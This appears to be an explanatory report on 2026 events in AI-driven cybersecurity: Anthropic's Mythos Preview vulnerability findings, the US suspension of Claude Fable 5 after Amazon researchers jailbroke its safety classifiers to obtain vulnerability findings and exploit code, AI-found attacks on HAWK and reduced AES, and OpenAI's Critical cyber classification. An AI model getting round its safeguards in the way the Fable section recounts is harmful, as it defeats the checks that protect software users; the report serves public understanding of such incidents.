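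Keeping Mythos Preview private gives defenders much less of a head start if cheap public models can find the same flaws. Anthropic partly conceded this. Carlini and colleagues advised companies to begin with models already on sale, which they expected to find "many hundreds" of vulnerabilities, and said the new model's main advantage was in writing exploits. The security writer Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos Preview was any better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

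Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human guidance, while an independent research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit it only with guidance.

Any such replication is hard to interpret if the model was given guidance. Once a flaw is public, a researcher can show a small model the faulty function and ask what is wrong with it. That is far easier than the original task, in which Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files without knowing whether any contained a flaw. A model that correctly flags the faulty function might also flag dozens of harmless ones, and someone would have to check them all.

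Still, this objection does not rule out small models, because Anthropic itself pointed each copy of Mythos Preview at a single file, and anyone could run a cheap model over every file in the same way. A fair comparison would give both models the same complete program and budget, and count their false alarms as well as their discoveries.

### What officials made of it

Most governments had to react without testing the model. Ireland's NCSC based its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* on Anthropic's published material and noted that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing". The agency still thought the described abilities appeared to be a significant change. The Irish Examiner's *Powerful AI should not be released without safeguards* reported that it also wanted developers to put safeguards in place and consult national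 agencies before releasing such tools. The Isle of Man government's cyber-security centre, Isle of Man CSC, attributed the lack of independent evaluation to Anthropic's restrictions on access, which it considered a responsible measure.

Britain was better placed because it had AISI's results, which the government cited in an open letter to businesses. According to The Record, the letter described the model as more capable at cyber offence than any AISI had assessed before, but also stressed the limits of the test. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, expected AI to expose organisations that had neglected their security.

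Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US government officials. Its announcement did not name any agency or say whether any could use the model. The Trump administration had not commented by the following day, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Relations were already strained because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal court had put that label on hold. By June, Anthropic was crediting the US government with helping it prepare to expand Glasswing.

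The broadest official warning came on 22 June from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued by the agencies' leaders, predicted that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) noted that the leaders named no AI company, so their statement cannot be taken as endorsing Anthropic's figures. NTD also made the forecast more specific, reporting that AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* gave leaders the agencies' fairly ordinary practical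 advice, which was to get the basics right and act quickly.

### Confirmed flaws and patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 provided the first substantial check on the company's severity estimates. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, found another 493 to be real but less serious, and rejected 165. They therefore upheld the model's ratings in 62% of these cases, well below the 89% agreement in April's smaller sample. Anthropic still projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws at the new rate, so its claim of "thousands" remained plausible.

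Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare found 400 of them and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. But Anthropic did not break down most of the total in a way that outsiders could check.

On the same day, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws across 281 open-source projects, of which maintainers had patched only 97. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write fixes. Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The company pointed out that many reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period.

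About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws but the ledger only 202. Of the findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that the maintainers apply and that the model does not have.

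Garrity also doubted Anthropic's rate of confirmed flaws, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company marks an entry as withdrawn even when it has only edited the details and given the finding a new hash. However, the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates the number of useful discoveries.

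By 2 November the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched had risen from about 6% to 12%. The November figure covers all of Anthropic's models, not only Mythos Preview. The report totals had fallen since October because Anthropic discovered that many of the findings were duplicates. Anthropic also published a comparison of the model's severity ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings. Of the findings the model had rated high or critical, the firms placed 96% in one of those two categories, but they agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. The comparison includes only findings on the disclosure ledger, so it may leave out many that the firms rejected.

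By then, outsiders could examine some of the flaws themselves. The dashboard linked to about 95 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including those for the FreeBSD flaw from April and a critical flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

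## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Three days later the US government restricted it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until 1 July. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had given the warning that led to the restriction, and its researchers had written a report that was not public. Anthropic, which had itself warned of danger in April, argued that the danger was now being exaggerated.

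### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It warned at the launch that perfect protection against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) was probably impossible. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent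 thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Amazon's researchers then reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, used anonymous sources to trace how the report reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How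 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them, so readers can't tell whether they had seen the report or competed with Anthropic. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). In both accounts, the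 government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before using any legal power, and Anthropic declined. The accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew about the alleged threat when it declined.

They also differ about the launch. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object.

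### The order and its legal basis

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Although the letter did not strictly order a shutdown, the administration had asked for one that afternoon. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the licence requirement the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

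The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security noted, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found problems with his use of them. The first regulates military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

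A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The usual example is handing over source code. Fable's users get answers but never see the code or the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release, and noted that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has often complained about.

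In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before the letter became public. He thought that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he doubted that this could justify cutting off all foreign use unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He also pointed out that in January the House had felt the need to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

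On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what technical tests supported the order, who had carried them out, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court.

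### Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She co-authored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and is a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

She found much less in the report than the government had. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with flaws already listed in public catalogues, and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, the report was not evidence that Fable could find unknown flaws, the ability that had made Mythos Preview alarming. She concluded that the model had done routine defensive work and that nobody had bypassed anything. She thought Anthropic could not remove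 the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she could judge only the document it gave her. She could not know what else Jassy or the five other companies had told officials. Other security professionals signed an open letter with her asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but by her account they had not read the report, so their signatures do not support her assessment of it.

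Anthropic's first response was close to hers. On 12 June it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account and mentioned the exploit code that the first statement had left out. By then the company had repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

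If these results are right, it is hard to argue that the report revealed an unusual danger. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and it did not publish the test conditions. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, and a more ambitious attacker might have done more with the same technique. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no "Mythos-level" abilities. It did concede, as Moussouris had not, that the researchers had obtained a behaviour the safeguards were supposed to block. It placed that behaviour in the safety margin, among requests it blocks only out of caution.

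Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", which is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's account of catalogued and planted flaws. Other officials focused on Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had openly acknowledged the possibility, and it suspects that every company's models can be jailbroken.

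Politics may also have played a part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote that from Anthropic's perspective, the order looked like an overreaction at best and the continuation of a vindictive campaign at worst.

### The terms of return

Access came back in two stages, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained restricted. Reddie (2026) described the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. The order makes some sense, since the government could vet every organisation on the list but not Fable's users. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's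 Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), and Fable returned the next day after about 18 days offline. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

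Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would hurt defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix. She seems to have been at least partly right about the harm to defenders, because Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that fairly summarises CAISI's view, it weakens the case for the order, because the old safeguards were the ones Fable had when Lutnick restricted it.

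Anthropic also listed four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It did not say which of these, if any, Lutnick had required. Some continued work the two sides were already doing.

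Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's finding shows that a scale would be useful but would not settle every dispute. Anthropic's officials had told the government that the technique was relatively simple, which would raise its scores for effort and perhaps for ease of learning, but the company's tests would put its score for going beyond existing tools near zero. Anthropic has not explained how to weigh a high score against a low one.

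### Whether to act before checking

The case for acting first is that a government can reverse a suspension, but nobody can take back an exploit once an attacker has it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive and called a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move", with the technical merits to be argued afterward. Officials could not ask the public to check the report, because publishing it would have given the technique to everyone with access to Fable. Amazon was a credible source because it had capable researchers and a large investment that the news could hurt. Anthropic had also spent two months telling governments how dangerous this class of model was, so officials had the company's own account of how bad the results could be if its safeguards were failing.

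But the suspension also did harm. It took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was hardly a reason to cut them off. The suspension also affected allies as much as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, complained to Reuters that the order even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers lost very little, because they could get the same help from models still on sale.

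The precedent is also worrying. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government willing to act on one could act against almost any developer. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. That distinction may be sound, but outsiders could not test it without seeing the evidence.

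The government could have checked the report without publishing it, by having CAISI repeat the researchers' work in private on Fable and a few older models. This need not have taken long, since Anthropic claimed to have made a similar comparison by the evening of 12 June. A hold of a few days during that check would have been fairly easy to defend, even if the report had turned out to be trivial. An order lasting more than two weeks, with no published evidence or public criteria for lifting it, is much harder to defend.

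Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that it should have this power when a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, provided that the law protects companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amazon's report was, loosely, a third-party assessment. But Anthropic said that when the order arrived, the government had described its evidence only verbally, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger.

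## The attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, four weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld in April, had done most of the research for both. One attack weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The other was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES. The government had never published its evidence against Fable, but Anthropic released full technical papers on both attacks and, for HAWK, a program that recovers private keys. Cryptographers could check the HAWK result, so they mostly argued about how new it was and how much it mattered.

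### How HAWK disguises a lattice

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes that could resist quantum computers, and HAWK was one of the entries. It had short signatures and fast signing. In May 2026 it became the only lattice-based candidate to reach the third round. In the conference talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recalled that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, an older lattice scheme that NIST is standardizing.

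HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the set of points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. In two dimensions, the owner might choose the steps (2, 1) and (1, 1) as a private key. Combinations of these steps reach every point in the lattice. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and a number that fixes the angle between them, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. To forge a signature, an attacker needs whole-number steps that fit those three figures, but not necessarily the original steps, since (1, 2) and (1, 1) also fit. Anyone can solve the two-dimensional version by trial and error, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions.

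Cryptographers call this the lattice isomorphism problem. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as recognising that two lattices are the same shape viewed in different ways.

### The symmetry that Claude found

A symmetry of a lattice is a rotation or reflection that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does with graph paper. HAWK's lattice has an enormous number of symmetries, but its public key reveals only a few. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one more could reduce the recovery of a private key to a problem with at most half as many dimensions, which would halve HAWK's bits of security. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

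Claude found one in HAWK's arithmetic. The private key is a two-by-two table, and each entry is a list of *n* whole numbers (512 in HAWK-512). HAWK treats each list as a polynomial in a quantity called ζ (zeta). Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every second number in the list. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis, describes the attack, which compares the private key with its sign-flipped copy.

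It begins with the table, called V here, that turns the private key into that copy. The attacker cannot calculate V directly without the private key. But V must satisfy two sets of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The whole-number solutions to these equations form a new lattice, in which V is one of the shortest steps. This lattice has only *n* dimensions, while HAWK's designers had expected attackers to work in one with 2*n*.

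The attacker then searches the new lattice for its shortest steps. Straznickas and Weis adapted an algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, that searches at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions at a time. It produces *n* + 2 candidates, and a test for odd and even numbers eliminates all but V and its negative. V supplies the extra symmetry, which van Gent and Pulles's method turns into a working private key by running Ducas's algorithm again.

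All the earlier attacks of this type that Straznickas and Weis knew of had used complex conjugation instead. Much of the gain came from trying a different operation, since complex conjugation gives a lattice with 3*n*/2 dimensions in the same construction.

### How much weaker HAWK became

The work of searching a lattice grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a smaller search saves a great deal. The estimates for the three versions are:

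| Version | Dimensions per search, before and after | Work to recover a key, before | Work to recover a key, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 and 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 and 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 and 513 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

A gate is one elementary operation in a computer circuit. For HAWK-512, the new attack reduces the work from 2¹⁵⁰ gates to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about 4.4 trillion. The attack is still impractical, because a million machines, each performing a billion gates a second, would need about ten billion years to complete it.

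The figures for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic's announcement and use a different scale. Straznickas and Weis put a single search at 2⁷⁴ gates before the attack and 2⁵² gates after it.

Anthropic said that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, yet 108 is well over half of 150. The halving applies roughly to the size of each search. To reach a total they could prove, Straznickas and Weis multiplied the work needed for one search by an upper limit on the number of searches, nearly 2²² for HAWK-512. They also made a less cautious estimate, using the methods behind the HAWK designers' own security claims, and got about 2⁸¹ for HAWK-512 and 2¹⁴⁷ for HAWK-1024, which is much closer to half. The widely quoted figures therefore probably understate the damage.

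By that estimate, HAWK-1024 now offers roughly the security that HAWK-512 was designed to provide. But its signatures take up 1,221 bytes, compared with 555 for HAWK-512, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026), so switching to it would mean losing HAWK's compactness.

Straznickas and Weis ran the whole attack on HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version the designers included for cryptanalysts to practise on. They recovered the private keys for two public keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. They did not attempt HAWK-512.

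The attack does not work on Falcon, and Anthropic said that it did not affect lattice-based cryptography in general. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a later paper on lattice problems, supports that view. It attributes the weakness to the algebraic structure that HAWK added, not to the lattice isomorphism problem itself. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace any software.

### The attack on seven rounds of AES

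The second attack is on AES-128 reduced from its ten rounds to seven. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, explains how the attack improves on a method from 2013.

The method focuses on four rounds in the middle of the cipher. Suppose someone feeds these rounds 256 inputs that differ only in their first byte (a number from 0 to 255) and records the first byte of each output. There are 256²⁵⁶ possible lists of results, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them. An attacker can compute the lists needed for the attack in advance, without the key, and store them in an enormous table.

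The attacker next asks the victim to encrypt chosen messages, and guesses enough bytes of the key to strip away the outer rounds. The resulting list will be in the table if the guess is right, and almost certainly won't be if it is wrong. In 2010 other cryptographers noticed that one unknown byte changed only the order of the list, so an attacker who ignored the order did not have to guess that byte. The 2013 attack still required guessing nine bytes.

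Claude found a way to avoid guessing one of the nine bytes. That byte changes the values in the list because it passes through the S-box, the fixed table that AES uses to scramble each byte. The changes are predictable because the S-box is built from a formula based on reciprocals. Once the attacker takes reciprocals of the stored values, the unknown byte's only effect is to multiply them all by one number and add another.

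An example with ordinary numbers shows why this helps. Multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17. The gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, but the second gap is still twice the first. Someone can therefore match the two lists by comparing the ratios of their gaps, without knowing the 3 or the 5. Claude's method, which it named the Möbius Bridge, calculates a fingerprint with the same property in the 256-element number system that AES uses.

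The attacker no longer has to try 256 values for that byte, which reduces the number of trials from 2⁹⁶ to 2⁸⁸. But each trial now includes calculating a fingerprint, and doing this the obvious way would cancel the entire gain. Claude found shortcuts that reduced a trial to about 1,690 table lookups, compared with 1,280 in the 2013 attack. The new attack is therefore about 194 times faster than the 2013 one (256 × 1,280 ÷ 1,690). Further shortcuts raise this to about 800, though Nasr and Carlini acknowledged that the higher figure depends more on how the work is counted.

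The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of data. The independent walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just transmitting them at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. Because data is now a much larger obstacle than computation, Nasr and Carlini conceded that "the overall complexity of our attack has not improved". Another version of their attack needs less data but more memory and computation. The largest of these three requirements is then about 6.5 times smaller than the previous best, 2⁹⁹. Neither version affects the full ten-round cipher.

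### Finding an attack and checking it

Anthropic estimated that each result cost about $100,000 in charges for using the model. Finding, developing and verifying the HAWK attack took about 60 hours. Claude produced the main idea for the AES attack after about three days on the seven-round problem and refined it over a few more days. Two researchers then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack was correct. They were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker.

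The attack on HAWK was easier to verify than the one on reduced AES because people can run it. In its last step, the attack program signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's reference software.

Nobody can run the full AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in pieces. They ran every stage on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size, seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 of the keys they had planted, but they supplied the answers to the two stages that nobody could carry out. They also verified part of the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, questioned whether the speed-up on paper would hold in practice. Nasr and Carlini had partly answered this by timing the basic operations of the old and new attacks, but those timings cannot establish how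 the whole attack would perform, because nobody could build the machines it needs.

The same difference appeared in Anthropic's follow-up work. Claude found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic had not finished analysing the new attack but was already much more confident in it than in the AES result, because it could choose a random key and watch the program recover it.

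AI can also speed up the checking. In June 2026 Cong Ling and three other cryptographers published an apparently far more serious attack on HAWK, which would run in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent about two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a toy version with *n* = 8, the crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials, and with *n* = 16 it failed in all 51. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and the four cryptographers accepted his finding. But one faulty assumption is enough to invalidate an attack, whereas Nasr and Carlini had to convince themselves that every step of theirs was correct.

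Two successful attacks also give little indication of how often the model fails. Anthropic described these as the strongest it had found, and its improvements to attacks on three other algorithms, including the old hash function SHA-1, were less than tenfold. CryptanalysisBench gives broader evidence because it has a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic built it with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, and the tasks cover six families of algorithm, according to 0dev's *Anthropic and Academic Partners Introduce CryptanalysisBench to Evaluate LLMs*. However, The Hacker News pointed out that the benchmark tested Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview, so its scores do not measure the success rate of the model that found the two attacks.

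### From private warning to withdrawal

Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, within weeks of NIST's decision to advance the scheme. The designers reviewed the work. Straznickas and Weis said their advice on crediting earlier researchers was especially useful, and that giving such credit was harder when an AI had done much of the research. Anthropic also gave advance copies to US government and industry partners it did not name.

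On 28 July, as the papers came out, an Anthropic researcher posted the attack on the public mailing list for NIST's competition. A cryptographer replied that the result checked out. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) put the reply at about five hours after the post and the withdrawal at about 17 hours after it. A cryptographer can check the mathematical reduction in that time without running the program, and The Hacker News found no independent rerun of the key recovery when it looked on 29 July.

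HAWK's team withdrew the scheme after confirming that the attack roughly halved the size of the search. They could decide quickly because they had known about the attack since June.

HAWK had no users for coordinated disclosure to protect, so the delay was useful mainly because it let HAWK's designers check the attack and correct the credits. The drawback was that other cryptographers kept studying HAWK without knowing how far Anthropic had got. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had helped to find a weaker attack eleven days before the announcement. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive two days after the announcement, describes another. For HAWK-512, its method needs searches in up to 385 dimensions, fewer than the 513 that Ducas's algorithm needs on its own but many more than the 257 that Anthropic's attack needs. This may be the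 work Leiden University meant when it reported that a human had reached similar results later that week.

Anthropic could afford to publish everything because neither attack endangered anyone, and it left open what researchers should do about one that did.

### How new the results were, and how much people helped

Green thought the HAWK result was very meaningful and the AES result "much, much less interesting". HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard until the attack, whereas the AES attack modestly improved on an impractical one from 2013. The HAWK attack worried him because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, and many other public-key schemes have had too little scrutiny to rule out similar surprises. He was less worried about symmetric ciphers such as AES, whose messy construction gives an attacker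 less structure to work with.

The researchers closest to HAWK also stressed that much of the attack already existed. Van Gent told Leiden University that, looking back, he and Pulles had been "one modest step" away from it. Saarinen wrote that HAWK's team knew most of the ingredients. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and choosing the right direction is harder than taking the final step.

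Ling, whose own attack had just failed, was much more impressed. On the NIST forum he called the result "a historic moment in cryptology" and said that AI had outpaced his team twice, by finding the better attack on HAWK and by helping to expose the error in theirs.

These views are closer than they sound. Human researchers had identified the kind of symmetry an attacker needed, and Claude could not have used it as it did without their work. But van Gent and Pulles had published that target in 2025, and in May 2026 NIST had asked for more analysis of HAWK's number system. Specialists therefore had good reason to look for the missing step. It is easier to call that step modest now that it is public, but Claude was the first known to have found it.

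There was a similar disagreement about the human contribution. For HAWK, one researcher with a background in theoretical computer science supervised several copies of the model, mostly advising them on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and another worked out how to use it. For AES, Nasr and Carlini described the discovery as completely autonomous, and Willison (2026) noted that humans intervened mainly to encourage the model not to give up.

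The researcher's encouragement kept Claude working on AES. Claude first concluded that there was nothing easy left to find in AES, and later proposed switching to another cipher. The researcher refused, told it to attack seven rounds, and insisted on something worth publishing. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* reasonably objects that the model did not decide for itself to study AES or to publish. The mathematical idea still seems to have been Claude's. Anthropic released a record of the session in which the idea appeared, but it is a rewritten version that summarises the programs Claude ran and their output, so outsiders cannot retrace every step.

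Some headlines greatly overstated what the attacks had done. The Hacker News used "cracked" in its headline, and Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that the flaw left HAWK "broken". Cryptographers often call a scheme broken once an attack beats its promised security, and HAWK was broken in that sense. Ducas said it was not completely broken, because it can still be used safely at a larger, uncompetitive size. HAWK was never designed to encrypt messages, and the attacks did not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST had already approved, but most readers would take "cracked" to mean that somebody could now read their messages.

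## OpenAI's declaration of a Critical cyber capability, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, ten days after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It gave no test results. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first time it had placed a model at that level. A classification like this gives outsiders no particular flaw or exploit to check, and OpenAI had both written the definition of "Critical" and decided whether Astra met it.

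### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

The description is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

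A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find and write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Zero-day exploits use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The other is to take a broad goal and devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many", or how "reasonably hardened" differs from "hardened". OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI's own explanations also blur the line between High and Critical. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described a High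 model as one that could, for example, write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems over a network. That sounds a lot like Critical, except that a Critical model must do this to many systems and without help.
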